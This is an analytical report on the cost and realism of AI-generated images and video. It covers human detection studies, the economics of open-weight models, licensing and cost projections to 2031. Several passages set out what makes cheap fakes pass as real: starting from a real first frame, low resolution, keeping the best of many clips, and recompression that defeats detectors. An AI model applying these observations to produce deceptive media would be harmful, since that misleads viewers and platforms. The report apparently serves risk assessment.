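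*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) tested whether 165 users could identify AI-generated pictures of men and women in ordinary settings. They were right 53.8 percent of the time. Pavão had run each prompt through Midjourney v7 several times and kept the most realistic results, reasoning that people who post fakes do the same. Even so, accuracy on individual images ranged from 26 to 87 percent. In a much larger online quiz by Microsoft, people got 62 percent of about 287,000 judgements right.

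Some compositions are harder to fake than others. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people correctly identified 76 percent of the generated images and 74 percent of the real photographs. The paper's examples of obvious fakes include a full-body image that 99 percent of viewers caught and a posed group that 95 percent caught. The models have improved since, and *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a study in which detection fell substantially for images from more advanced generators.

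None of these tests included Z-Image, the very cheap open image model. The StyleGAN2 result makes it very likely that faces from such a model would pass as real, but there is no such evidence for groups, full bodies or busy scenes.

### What near-chance scores leave out

Everyone in these tests knew that some of the material was fake, and that changes how people watch. In the first eye-tracking study, participants described what happened in 20 clips, then judged whether another 20 were real. In one generated clip, a stick bursts a balloon, and partway through, the stick becomes two. Participants who were describing the clip looked mainly at the burst, while those judging whether it was real spent more time on the stick. Pavão's users took 7.3 seconds per image on average, and their quick answers were close to random. A clip that people recognize as fake in a laboratory could easily pass as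 real on a social feed, where they scroll fast and aren't looking for faults.

Ordinary viewers, though, can often also hear the sound, see who posted a clip and look for other footage of the same event. The tests removed most of these clues to isolate the picture, so a low score shows that people had trouble telling real from synthetic by the picture alone. They might still doubt the story attached to it.

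Viewers who doubt everything also score 50 percent, so that score doesn't mean viewers trust what they see. In *Synthetic Realities*, viewers recognized real footage of natural environments only about 48 percent of the time. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), some participants who watched the unaltered version of a video said it had been digitally altered.

These false alarms can outnumber the fakes caught when most footage is real. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 clips in a feed are fake, and viewers perform as they did on *DF26*. They would catch 26 of the fakes but also reject 228 of the 950 real clips, so about nine in ten of the clips they called fake would be real. Exposure to AI video may make this worse. *Seeing is not believing*, a study of 100 people, found that those who had first watched labelled AI videos reported more doubt about the human-made videos that followed.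 More suspicious viewers would catch more fakes, but they would also reject more real clips, because suspicion wouldn't help them tell cheap fakes from real footage.

### Tests of fast open models

Most of the models above run only on their makers' servers. Two 2026 studies include accelerated open-weight models, which are more relevant to the cost of generating video at home or on rented chips.

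In the first, *DF26*, Shykula and colleagues took real clips of people addressing a camera or giving interviews, had a language model describe each one, and gave the descriptions to seven video models. They also used the three open models to make versions that continued from the real clip's first frame. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged muted five-second clips without knowing how many were fake. The test used a distilled version of LTX 2.3.

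| Model | Starting point | Fakes spotted | Average accuracy | Minutes per clip on an H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX 2.3, distilled | Real first frame | 25% | 51% | 3 |
| LTX 2.3, distilled | Text | 45% | 61% | 3 |
| Wan 2.2 | Real first frame | 34% | 55% | 33 |
| Wan 2.2 | Text | 52% | 64% | 33 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Real first frame | 46% | 61% | 12 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Text | 43% | 59% | 12 |
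| Veo 3.1 | Text | 47% | 62% | closed model |
| Kling 3.0 | Text | 58% | 67% | closed model |
| Wan 2.6 | Text | 75% | 76% | closed model |
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | Text | 77% | 76% | closed model |

With a real first frame, the distilled LTX model met the standard. Viewers called its clips fake 25.2 percent of the time, about as often as they did real clips. That rate is based on 107 answers, so the true average accuracy could plausibly be about 4 points higher or lower. At the late-November rent of $6.88 an hour, the LTX model's three minutes on an H200 cost 34 cents, compared with $3.78 for Wan 2.2, yet its clips were no easier to spot as fake.

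Much of the realism here comes from the first frame, which supplies a real face, real lighting and a real room. The model has to add only five seconds of talking. When LTX started from text, average accuracy rose to 61 percent, about the same as for Veo 3.1. The test also doesn't show that a gaming card could have made these clips, since the H200 has 141 GB of memory and an RTX 5090 has 32 GB.

In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. They gave nine models the first frames of 1,830 real clips of events such as wars, disasters, accidents and public events, and had each model generate two to eight seconds of silent video. Twenty reviewers labelled the clips "real", "uncertain" or "generated". The reviewers labelled 22.8 percent of the real clips "generated".

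This study also comes closest to isolating the effect of acceleration, because it includes both Wan2.2 and Wan2.2 Lightning, a faster version that runs only a few steps. Reviewers spotted 67.5 percent of the ordinary model's clips and 66.6 percent of the fast version's. With roughly 5,500 judgements on each, that gap could easily be chance, so running fewer steps made no detectable difference to whether people took the clips for real. Neither version was close to passing, though, with average accuracy at 72 percent for both if an "uncertain" counts as half right.

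Closed models did better on these scenes. On the same measure, reviewers averaged 59 percent on Seedance 2.0, 62 percent on Kling, and 69 percent on a Runway model, well above the 57 percent in Runway's own test. But each reviewer judged roughly 2,700 clips, and that much practice probably made them better than typical viewers at telling real clips from generated ones.

*DF26* found no such advantage for closed models. A likely reason is that a person talking to a camera moves little, while a flood or a crowd contains many things a model can get wrong. *DF26* also gave only the open models a real first frame.

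A producer can make up for a weaker model by generating many clips and keeping the best. Liang and colleagues found 633 generated clips that all five reviewers who saw them called real. Of these, 119 came from the open models, or about one in 62 of those models' clips. If every clip had been equally convincing, only about one in 800 would have achieved this by chance, so some clips are much more convincing than others.

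A JetDiffusion clip costs about 1.1 cents. If one in 62 of its clips were this convincing, each success would cost 68 cents in computing, plus roughly $2.50 for an editor paid $30 an hour to spend about five minutes watching them all. The rate for the closed models was one in 17, and 17 five-second clips cost about $12 at Seedance 2.0's price of 14 cents a second. Generating many clips and keeping the best can therefore keep a cheap model competitive even on hard scenes, provided the producer can recognize the good ones.

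That JetDiffusion figure is hypothetical, because no published real-or-fake test appears to cover JetDiffusion, TurboDiffusion, SparkDiffusion or FastH3. Wan2.2 Lightning shows that cutting steps can be harmless, but the fastest systems also skip most attention comparisons and use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers. It is not yet known whether viewers notice the combined effect.

### Why benchmark scores cannot replace viewers

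Developers of fast models usually report VBench scores, which poorly predict whether a clip looks real. The second eye-tracking study tested this with fifty people, who watched clips from a pool of 300 made by five commercial models. Each viewer either took a clip for real or rated its realism from one to five. Shi and colleagues counted a mistaken "real" as a five and called a clip realistic if its average was above three. By that measure, 55 percent of the clips were realistic. They then trained a program to predict whether a clip was realistic from seven VBench measures, including smoothness of motion, flicker and picture quality.

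The program was right 60 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for always answering "realistic". A program that used only data on where viewers had looked was right 71 percent of the time, so the VBench measures did not capture everything that could be predicted.

VBench measures such as these rate general qualities of a clip, but a viewer can recognize a fake from a single flaw. The juice clip could score well for smooth motion, steady background and sharp picture, since none of those measures checks whether the level falls as the juice pours. A clip in which little happens can score well for consistency. The scores also change for reasons unrelated to realism, such as longer prompts.

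Preference votes have a different weakness, because they can favor models whose fakes are easier to catch. Among the seven models in *DF26*, Grok Imagine 1.0 had the highest rating in blind votes on Artificial Analysis, yet viewers caught its fakes most often. HunyuanVideo 1.5 had the lowest rating, and viewers caught its text-based clips least often. Voters may reward polished lighting and composition that make a clip look like an advertisement, whereas real footage of someone talking is often plain. JetDiffusion's near-tie with the original Wan2.1 in a preference test is therefore weak evidence that viewers would take its clips for real.

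### Which content already passes cheaply

Still portraits and short, silent clips of a stranger talking have met the standard at low cost, though the clips were generated from a real first frame. Extending the edges of real footage comes close to meeting it. Viewers spotted Wan VACE's additions 32 percent of the time in historical scenes, where they may expect film to look odd, and 61 percent in natural environments. Runway's results suggest that animals and buildings are also easy to fake, but Runway's model is closed, and nobody has repeated the test with a fast open one.

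Low resolution should help cheap models pass as real, because it hides fine detail such as skin texture and lettering. This is an inference, since the video tests mostly used clips at about 720p or higher and none compared the same clip at two resolutions. If it is right, a 480p clip that looks like a forwarded phone video could pass as real with much less computing than a sharp one.

Scenes with visible cause and effect don't yet pass as real. Viewers recognized most of the physics clips as synthetic, even those from Veo 3.1, and most of the crisis footage from open models. SparkDiffusion's lower physics score suggests that heavily accelerating generation could make physics errors more common.

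Long scenes are largely untested, since the clips in these studies lasted 2 to 12 seconds. A longer scene gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If one five-second stretch in ten contained an obvious error (an invented rate), only 28 percent of one-minute scenes would have none (0.9^12 = 0.28). An editor cutting between separate shots could replace the bad ones by generating about 11 percent more video, but a single unbroken minute would take three or four full attempts on average. Camera drift in some fast streaming models would add to the problem.

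Synthetic video of someone speaking is harder to pass off as real when it has sound, because the voice has to be convincing and match the lips. Nearly all the video tests avoided this problem by muting the clips. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, viewers liked a video less when its sound and picture were out of sync, which suggests that they notice such faults or at least find them unpleasant. FastH3 generates sound quickly, but the sound can be worse than that of the slower original.

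A photograph shows the model what a person looks like but not how they move or talk, so a cheap clip that passes with strangers might not fool the subject's family, or voters who have watched a politician for years. *DF26* includes footage of politicians and other public figures but gives no separate human score for it, and most of its other speakers would be strangers to the viewers.

Automatic detectors could make passable fakes more expensive for anyone whose clips have to get past a platform's filters as well as its users. For now they add little to the cost, because they often fail on new video. Shykula and colleagues tried nine detectors trained on older face-swap videos, and the best scored 69.7 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Ordinary sharing weakens detectors further. When Liang and colleagues recompressed clips, halved their height and width, cut them to eight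 frames a second and added a news badge, the share of fakes caught by specially trained AI models fell from 46 to 1.4 percent. But retraining one detector on clips from a single open model raised its score to at least 93 on three commercial generators. Detectors can also catch fakes that people miss. Several scored around 80 on the LTX clips that people could not tell from real footage, and in the University of Florida study programs were up to 97 percent accurate on still faces that people could only guess at.

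## Whether better open models will keep being released

People who run an open model themselves pay only for computing, while users of a closed model pay whatever its owner charges. The Chinese company MiniMax offers MiniMax-H3 both as open weights and as a paid service. The service costs $4.80 a minute, or 8 cents a second, for 768p video with sound, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*. The accelerated version, FastH3, needs about 0.9 cents of rented computing per second of video. Pika sells its own adaptation of the weights, Pika H3 Flex, for 3.5 cents a second, so open weights can lower prices even for people who never download them.

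Outsiders also need open weights to speed a model up. Wu and colleagues needed Wan2.1's internal calculations as well as its clips to train JetDiffusion. A paid service returns only finished clips, so nobody outside the company could use this method on a closed model. The company can use the same methods itself, but it doesn't have to pass the savings on to customers.

### What it costs to train a model

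Training the original Stable Diffusion, an open image model released in 2022, took 150,000 hours on A100 processors. Emad Mostaque, who then ran the company behind it, valued that time at about $600,000. *Stretching Each Dollar* (2024) reported training an image model with 1.16 billion parameters for $1,890, compared with $28,400 for the best earlier low-cost method. In November 2026, *Asuka-FM* (Rodrigo González, Olmos and colleagues) reported training a much smaller image model on one gaming card for under $55.

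Video models cost more to train. Peng, Zheng and colleagues trained what they call a commercial-level video model for about $200,000 (*Open-Sora 2.0*, 2025). That was roughly a tenth of what commercial models cost to train, according to The Decoder's *Open-Sora 2.0 achieves competitive AI video quality*.

| Model | Year | Output | Cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 2022 | Images | about $600,000 | 150,000 hours on A100s at $4 |
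| *Stretching Each Dollar* | 2024 | Images | $1,890 | 2.6 days on eight H100s |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 2025 | Video | about $200,000 | Training that began from an existing image model, FLUX |
| Z-Image | 2025 | Images | under $630,000 | 314,000 hours on H800s |
| Lens | 2026 | Images | about $380,000 | 192,000 hours on A100s at an assumed $2 |
| Asuka-FM | 2026 | Images | under $55 | 161 hours on one RTX 4090 at $0.33 |

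Much of the saving in the cheapest training runs comes from processing only part of each picture. *Stretching Each Dollar* hides 75 percent of the patches from the main network during training. A small network first mixes information among all the patches, so the remaining quarter still carry some information about the rest. Asuka-FM does something similar in 9 of its 13 layers, which cuts the arithmetic by about half for a 512 × 512 image. It also trains on 256 × 256 images first and uses the larger size only in the later part of training.

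Video developers can save in the same way. *Faster, Cheaper Video Generation* describes Pyramidal Flow Matching, a training method from Yang Jin and colleagues. The method handles the noisiest stages at low resolution, much as LTX-2.5 does when it generates 4K video.

Better descriptions of the training pictures also help. *Lens* (2026) attributes part of its efficiency to captions averaging 109 words, from which the model learns more per picture than from short ones. Lens used about a fifth as much computing as Z-Image, after adjusting for chip speed. But the language model GPT-4.1 wrote captions for 800 million pictures. At its launch price of $8 per million tokens, those roughly 116 billion tokens would cost about $930,000 before any discount. The captions may therefore have cost more than the processor time.

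The other figures also leave out staff, failed experiments and components that other people had already trained. Asuka-FM, for example, uses a ready-made text encoder and the autoencoder from FLUX.2, an open image model. The models also differ in quality, so the drop from $600,000 to $55 is not a 10,000-fold fall in the cost of the same result. Z-Image cost about as much as Stable Diffusion had three years earlier, but its developers bought nearly seven times as much peak computing for the money and used it to make a better model.

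### Why leading video models cost more to train

Video developers have used their savings to build larger models, train on more data and generate longer clips with sound. The survey *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (2026) gives training costs from about $200,000 for an efficient commercial model to more than $60 million for a "world foundation" model such as Nvidia's Cosmos, which learns to simulate physical scenes.

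The start-up Sand.ai scaled up especially fast. Its MAGI-2 Preview, released in August 2026, has 114 billion parameters but uses only about 6 billion at a time, as 鹭羽 (2026), in *114B参数、6B激活，Sand.ai刚刚把全球首个千亿MoE视频生成模型开源了*, explains. The full MAGI-2 followed in November with 480 billion parameters, about 28 billion of them active, and roughly three times as much training data, according to 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026). A common rule of thumb gives the computing for the main training run:

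operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

6 × 28 billion × 4 trillion = 6.7 × 10²³

That is about 14 times the figure for the Preview. Training would take about 470,000 hours on an H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed, or $1.4 million at the late-November rental price. The true cost must be higher, because the rule leaves out failed runs, later fine-tuning, and attention between pieces, which takes a large share of the computation in video. A well-funded start-up could afford even several times that amount.

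Training cost also contributed to OpenAI's exit from video. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that the Sora team proposed a new model that would generate videos inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI rejected it because of the expense and gave up video generation. The money alone is unlikely to have been the reason, since even $60 million would have been half a percent of the $12 billion that OpenAI reportedly lost in one quarter of 2025. But at $3 an hour, $60 million pays for about 9,000 H100s for three months, and OpenAI had other uses for its chips.

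### Who releases weights

Several companies still release video models, but some of them now keep their newest versions closed.

| Company | Newest open video model | Newer closed version |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Wan 2.2 | Wan 2.6, 2.7 and 3.0 |
| Tencent | HunyuanVideo 1.5 | |
| Lightricks | LTX-2.5 (August 2026) | |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-H3 (July 2026) | H3 Max, apparently |
| Sand.ai | MAGI-2 Preview (August 2026) | MAGI-2, with weights promised |
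| Nvidia | Cosmos3-Super | |

Alibaba's retreat from open releases matters most because so much research on faster video started from Wan. Only one of the three Alibaba models in CodeSOTA's March 2026 ranking, Wan 2.2, had open weights. Some researchers have already moved to other models. Tang and colleagues chose MiniMax-H3 as the main model for their sparse attention work because of its strong output.

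Other companies have built on H3 as well. Pika H3 Flex, released in October, needs only six denoising steps and generates sound, according to gen-ai.news' *Pika-Labs releases Pika-H3-Flex open weights on Hugging Face* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* also lists Video Rebirth's Hyperflow H3. MiniMax used an earlier open model as H3's encoder, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B, which processes text and images.

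Open models can come with conditions. The licence for MiniMax's H3 limits commercial use to companies with less than $20 million in revenue, and MiniMax did not release the part that produces 2K video, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model*. People in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea need a separate licence. In *Any License Question Ask here!*, MiniMax attributes this requirement to unsettled regulation and its copyright litigation with Hollywood studios, and says the restriction means "not yet", not "not ever".

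Those licence conditions raise costs mainly for people who follow them. A large American studio may have to use MiniMax's paid service or negotiate. But as one commenter on MiniMax's page pointed out, nothing stops anyone from downloading the files. A licence is unlikely to deter someone making deceptive clips.

Open image models include Z-Image, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2. Black Forest Labs has openly released several versions of FLUX.2 but sells the strongest, FLUX.2 Max, only as a service.

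### How far open models trail

In mid-2026 the best open video model went from far behind the closed ones to level with them. The Elo scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* for June, *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* for August and *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* for October.

| Date and task | Best closed model | Best open model | Votes for the closed model |
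|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026, from text | Seedance 2.0, 1,211 | LTX-2.3 Fast, 976 | 79% |
| August 2026, from an image | Seedance 2.0, 1,191 | MiniMax-H3, 1,184 | 51% |
| October 2026, from an image | FLUX 3 Max and Seedance 2.5, 1,138 | MiniMax-H3, 1,140 | 50% |

The percentages are estimates for a direct contest, based on the scores. H3 closed the gap about four months after Seedance 2.0 came out. The change of task between June and August doesn't explain the improvement, because LTX-2.3 Fast was still 236 points behind Seedance 2.0 on the August ranking.

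One model family accounts for nearly all of that success. In late November, H3 scored 1,159 for generating video from text, Pika's adaptation of it scored 1,124, and the best unrelated open model on the list, LTX-2.5 Fast, scored 939. If MiniMax had kept H3 closed, the best open model would lose to it in about 78 percent of votes. MAGI-2 could make the supply of strong open models less dependent on one company. 量子位 reports that it took first place for generating video from an image, and that Sand.ai plans to release the weights as soon as possible.

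The latest comparison for images is older. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) reproduces a February 2026 ranking in which closed models held the top six places and the sixth was 82 points behind OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The best open model was therefore at least 82 points behind, so voters would have preferred GPT Image 1.5's picture at least 62 percent of the time.

Open models can produce convincing fakes cheaply without matching the best closed ones in these votes. LTX 2.3 ranks low, but videos from its distilled version passed as real in the *DF26* test when they continued from a real first frame.

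### Whether the releases will continue

Companies that are not yet market leaders have a good reason to release open models, which attract users and developers. MiniMax announced H3 as an open model while pricing its own service about 70 percent below Seedance, according to 雷峰网's *比 Seedance 便宜七成的模型，宣布开源*. It can still earn money from customers who don't want to run their own chips or who need 2K video. Pika similarly offers up to 768p in its open weights and higher resolutions through its paid service. Nvidia benefits because people who run open models need chips.

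When MiniMax announced a $2 billion funding round in July 2026, it also pledged that its chief executive would give 1 percent of the company's equity, from his own holdings, to support open-source AI over four years, until about 2030. The pledge doesn't commit MiniMax to opening any particular video model.

Better open models could also keep being released if several companies stopped, because everyone can use a single good release. If six companies each had a 50 percent chance of stopping by 2031 (an invented figure) and decided independently, the chance that all six would stop would be 0.5⁶, or under 2 percent. But their decisions are related, since Alibaba, Tencent, MiniMax and Sand.ai are all Chinese and a single change in Chinese policy could affect all four. A court ruling that made developers liable for what others do with their weights could deter companies everywhere.

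The commercial reasons for openness may also weaken as a model succeeds. Pika charges less than half of MiniMax's price for an adaptation of MiniMax's own model, and voters would prefer the original only about 55 percent of the time. This gives MiniMax a reason to keep its next model closed, as Alibaba has already done with Wan. Rising training costs give companies another reason, since a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a model needs to earn the money back.

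Future open models may also be too large to run at home. At 4 bits per parameter, MAGI-2's weights would fill 240 GB, more than seven times the memory of an RTX 5090. Users could rent chips instead, and each clip might still need only modest computing because only a small part of the model is active at once. For the much smaller Preview, 鹭羽 puts the computing cost of ten seconds of 1080p video at 0.5 yuan, or 0.7 cents a second.

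At least one open video model better than H3 will very probably be released by the end of 2028. MAGI-2 may be such a model within months, and gen-ai.news' *LTX-2.5* (2026) describes how Lightricks is still adding features to its open models, such as scenes with several shots. Releases will likely continue through 2031, but that is less certain, especially for models as good as the best closed ones.

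### If the releases stopped

Existing models would not become more expensive to run if companies stopped releasing new ones. Thousands of people already have copies of the weights, and a company that closes its next version cannot take them back. A clip from Wan2.1 or H3 could still get cheaper to generate as chip prices fall and software improves. For instance, MiniMax trained H3 to use sparse attention but at first released only the slower code for full attention.

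Existing open models would also limit what closed services could charge for similar quality. A service charging 20 cents a second would struggle to keep customers who could get an equally convincing clip from H3 for a few cents. Buyers would have to accept the closed companies' prices only for output that no open model could match, such as a long scene with believable physics.

If developers stopped releasing better open models, clips from the existing ones might no longer pass as real in 2031. Viewers could learn the usual faults of a model that had been in circulation for years, and developers could train detectors on its output. Each clip would still be cheap to generate, but a producer might have to make and discard more of them to get one that people believed.

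## What the trends imply for 2027 to 2031

At the end of 2026, a five-second 720p clip from a fast open model costs about 1.2 cents in rented computing. It will probably cost about 0.4 cents at the end of 2028 and 0.1 cents in 2031. If chips stay scarce, it could still cost 1.2 cents in 2031. If several things go well, it could cost hundreds of times less.

### The starting point

JetDiffusion makes a 4.8-second clip in 4.11 seconds on a GB300. At the late-November B300 rent reported by EconoTimes, that costs:

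4.11 ÷ 3,600 × $10.85 = 1.24 cents

JetDiffusion speeds up a model from early 2025, but a newer model gives a similar figure. Nvidia's system built on MiniMax-H3 makes a five-second clip in 6.85 seconds on a GB200. That chip typically rented for $9.38 an hour in mid-November, according to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, so the clip cost 1.8 cents to make.

Gaming cards are much cheaper for this job. A GB300 generates the JetDiffusion clip 2.8 times faster than an RTX 5090 but rents for 16 times as much. The clip costs 0.22 cents on an RTX 5090 at $0.67 an hour, the typical rent that overfeed.news lists. Runpod's *Rent NVIDIA RTX 5090 GPUs from $1.39/hr* lists the card at $0.69 an hour in the "community" cloud and $1.39 in the "secure" cloud, where the clip would cost 0.45 cents.

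The RTX 5090's cost advantage may shrink. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) reports that by September the cheapest American listings had passed $5,000, up from a launch price of $1,999. But the card's rent could rise almost sixfold before the clip cost as much to make on it as on a GB300. The projection uses the GB300 figure because larger models won't fit on a gaming card.

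### Three cases

The estimate for each case is the 1.24 cents multiplied by the change in the price of a fixed amount of computing, then divided by the software gain. The estimates are in 2026 dollars and leave out rejected clips, idle chips and profit.

In the **continued scarcity** scenario, the price of computing rises 50 percent a year through 2028, as it did in 2026, and 10 percent a year after that. Software improves 1.5-fold by 2028 and threefold by 2031, the low end of the range for further savings.

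**Steady rents.** The price of computing stays where it is. Software improves threefold by 2028 and tenfold by 2031, the central estimate.

**Glut and a new design.** In this scenario, the price of computing falls by a third a year, the rate at which Epoch AI found chips getting cheaper from 2023 to 2025. The longer-term pace is similar. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, a gain of about 49 percent a year, which is equivalent to prices falling by a third. Software improves 2.5-fold a year, close to its pace in 2026. That compounds to 98-fold by 2031, about three times the top of the range for known methods, so a new kind of model would have to supply the rest.

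| Case | Date | Price of computing | Software gain | Arithmetic | Cost of the clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued scarcity | End of 2028 | × 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.24 × 2.25 ÷ 1.5 | 1.9 cents |
| Continued scarcity | 2031 | × 3.0 | 3 | 1.24 × 3.0 ÷ 3 | 1.2 cents |
| Steady rents | End of 2028 | × 1 | 3 | 1.24 ÷ 3 | 0.41 cents |
| Steady rents | 2031 | × 1 | 10 | 1.24 ÷ 10 | 0.12 cents |
| Glut and a new design | End of 2028 | × 0.45 | 6.25 | 1.24 × 0.45 ÷ 6.25 | 0.09 cents |
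| Glut and a new design | 2031 | × 0.136 | 98 | 1.24 × 0.136 ÷ 98 | 0.002 cents |

If scarcity continues, the clip costs 50% more in 2028 than it does now, then returns to today's price. Even the peak of 1.9 cents is an eighth of what Google charges for five seconds of its cheapest silent 720p video. People already generating clips on rented chips would notice the increase, but it wouldn't make synthetic video unaffordable for anyone.

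Steady rents are the most likely of the three, because chip supply is growing fast while demand keeps absorbing it. The clip has about an 85 percent chance of being cheaper at the end of 2028 than at the end of 2026, and about a 95 percent chance for 2031. These estimates are judgements, and in the first two years they depend more on rents than on software.

### How far rents would have to rise

The rent that exactly cancels a software gain is today's rent multiplied by that gain:

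| Software gain | By | Rent that cancels it (GB300) | Yearly rise in rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | End of 2028 | $16 an hour | 22% |
| 3× | End of 2028 | $33 an hour | 73% |
| 3× | 2031 | $33 an hour | 25% |
| 10× | 2031 | $109 an hour | 58% |
| 30× | 2031 | $326 an hour | 97% |

These rental prices are for the current GB300. A chip twice as fast could rent for twice as much without making the clip more expensive.

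Software gains would outpace rising computing prices by less than the past year's hundredfold speed-ups suggest. If computing prices kept rising at their 2026 rate for five more years, they would be 7.6 times higher. That would cancel most of a tenfold software gain and leave the clip costing 0.94 cents.

Rents are unlikely to rise at that rate for five years. If they did, an H100 would rent for about $22 an hour. Epoch AI puts the chip's 2025 price at $26,000, which an owner would then recover in 48 days of continuous use, compared with about a year at today's rent. Chip prices would rise too, as they have for the RTX 5090, but returns that large would also attract manufacturers able to make competing chips. Two more years of rising rents are much more plausible, since new factories and power connections take about that long.

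### Still images

Z-Image's fast version generates an image in less than a second on an H800, a GPU similar to the H100. At the H100's late-November rental price of $2.95 an hour, an image costs at most 0.08 cents.

Images have less computing left to save, so reasonable software gains by 2031 are 1.5-fold under continued scarcity, threefold with steady rents and tenfold with a glut and a new design. Using the same computing prices as for video:

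continued scarcity: 0.082 × 3.0 ÷ 1.5 = 0.16 cents

steady rents: 0.082 ÷ 3 = 0.03 cents

glut and a new design: 0.082 × 0.136 ÷ 10 = 0.001 cents

An image is therefore more likely than a video clip to become more expensive, because there is less room for software improvements to offset higher rents. An increase would also matter less for images. A thousand would cost $1.64 in the worst of these cases, and choosing among them would take a person far longer than generating them.

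### A minute of convincing speech

An unbroken minute of someone talking would cost about 50 cents to generate, but nobody has shown that an open model can make one that holds up under close viewing, and a single visible mistake spoils the whole take. The estimate assumes four 15-second clips, each continuing from the last. FastH3 makes 15 seconds of video with sound in 47.2 seconds on a B200, which rented for $9.52 an hour in late November.

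The table shows how the cost depends on mistakes. The error rates are invented, and the calculation treats each five-second stretch as independent.

| Chance of a visible error in five seconds | Minutes with no error | Average attempts | Computing per good minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4% | 72 | $36 |
| 20% | 6.9% | 15 | $7.30 |
| 10% | 28% | 3.5 | $1.80 |
| 5% | 54% | 1.9 | $0.90 |

Cutting the error rate from 30 to 10 percent makes a usable minute of video 20 times cheaper, while better software is likely to make a short clip only 10 times cheaper by 2031. A more accurate model would be worth using even if it needed five times as much computing per second of video, because each attempt would cost more but a usable minute would still cost only a quarter as much as before.

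The cost of people's time sets a minimum here, however cheap the chips become. At a 30 percent error rate, an editor who stopped each attempt at its first mistake would still spend about 20 minutes watching failures, which costs $10 at $30 an hour. The standard may also rise as viewers learn to spot the usual faults, whereas the short clip only has to match a fixed level of quality.

The cost of this product will probably fall more steeply than that of a short clip, but it will fall in jumps as new models appear, and the timing is much harder to predict. The developer of the first model that can make it might also keep that model closed and charge a high price.

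### Testing the method on 2026

A forecaster in late 2025 could have applied the same formula. H100 rents had been falling about 21 percent a year, and software was making language models about three times cheaper each year. The forecaster would have started with TurboDiffusion, run on an RTX 5090 with the four steps that Zhang and colleagues recommend for the best quality. The card's lowest rent was then $0.25 an hour, according to TechRadar's *You can now rent a $3000 Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU*. A year later, the lowest rent on overfeed.news was $0.40 an hour.

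| | Late 2025 | Forecast for late 2026 | Actual, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest RTX 5090 rent per hour | $0.25 | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Time for the network passes | 32.7 s | 10.9 s | 10.6 s |
| Cost of the passes | 0.23 cents | 0.06 cents | 0.12 cents |

The forecast would have been almost exactly right about software but wrong about the direction of rental prices, which rose. The cost of generating the clip still fell by about half in a year of severe shortage. The two rental prices come from different marketplaces, so the true rise may be smaller. The drop in generation time is more reliable, because Wu and colleagues measured both systems. They also timed LightWan2.2, released in July, at 16.9 seconds, so the improvement came in two stages.

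A forecast of threefold yearly gains does much worse with an earlier starting point. From Wan2.1's release in early 2025, it implied about a sixfold saving by November 2026, but the actual saving on a GB300 was 119-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 estimate that the compute needed to train image classifiers halves every nine months does no better. It implies a 2.3-fold gain between TurboDiffusion and JetDiffusion, which is fairly close to the actual gain, but a gain of less than fivefold since early 2025.

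Correcting for this by expecting another hundredfold gain would be a mistake. Gundlach and colleagues describe a similar problem with language models. An earlier study had found that prices per token fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year, but their own estimate was only 5- to 10-fold, partly because they left out the technology's first years, when progress may have been unusually fast. Video generation may have just been through such a period.

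Forecasts of computing rents have had mixed success. In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis correctly expected rents to rise further, but the people who had told Carmen Li that computing would only get cheaper were wrong.

### What others expect

Zheng and colleagues forecast that generating an image would cost 0.012 cents by 2031, assuming that the price of computing would fall 30 percent a year. Rental prices rose instead, so for anyone who rents computing, the price would now have to fall about 40 percent a year to reach that figure on time.

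Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress to 2030 will slow because of limits on data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. Their upper estimate for AI in general is a 10- to 100-fold saving in computing by 2030, which is larger than the saving in the steady-rents case for video. The threefold yearly software gain that Gundlach and colleagues found for language models would be larger still, at 243-fold over five years. But short clips at today's quality probably resemble the easiest band of questions, where costs fell much more slowly.

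Futures markets may soon offer a forecast of GPU rents. Silicon Data already publishes expected rental prices up to 36 months ahead for the H100, B200 and A100, according to 杨's *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. The exchange operator CME planned to launch futures on H100 and B200 rents on 5 October but would not have regulators' approval in time, according to The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. A rival exchange, ICE, plans contracts that would include the RTX 5090, according to 新京报's *全球首个算力期货即将登场，AI行业定价权或面临洗牌* (2026).

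Futures prices for computing could be unusually informative because, as 杨 points out, nobody can store an idle hour of computing. A futures price for 2028 would therefore depend mostly on what traders expect rents to be in 2028, plus whatever they charge for bearing the risk. By contrast, the futures price of oil is tied to today's price because traders can store oil when they expect its price to rise.

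### What would favour each view

Rents and software will be easy to check at the end of 2027, and the gap between cheap and expensive services should be clear a year later.

| By | Observation | View it favours |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | An H100 rents for less than $2 an hour, its level in January 2026 | Costs keep falling |
| December 2027 | An open system makes JetDiffusion's clip in under 7 seconds on an RTX 5090, with no loss in blind comparisons | Costs keep falling |
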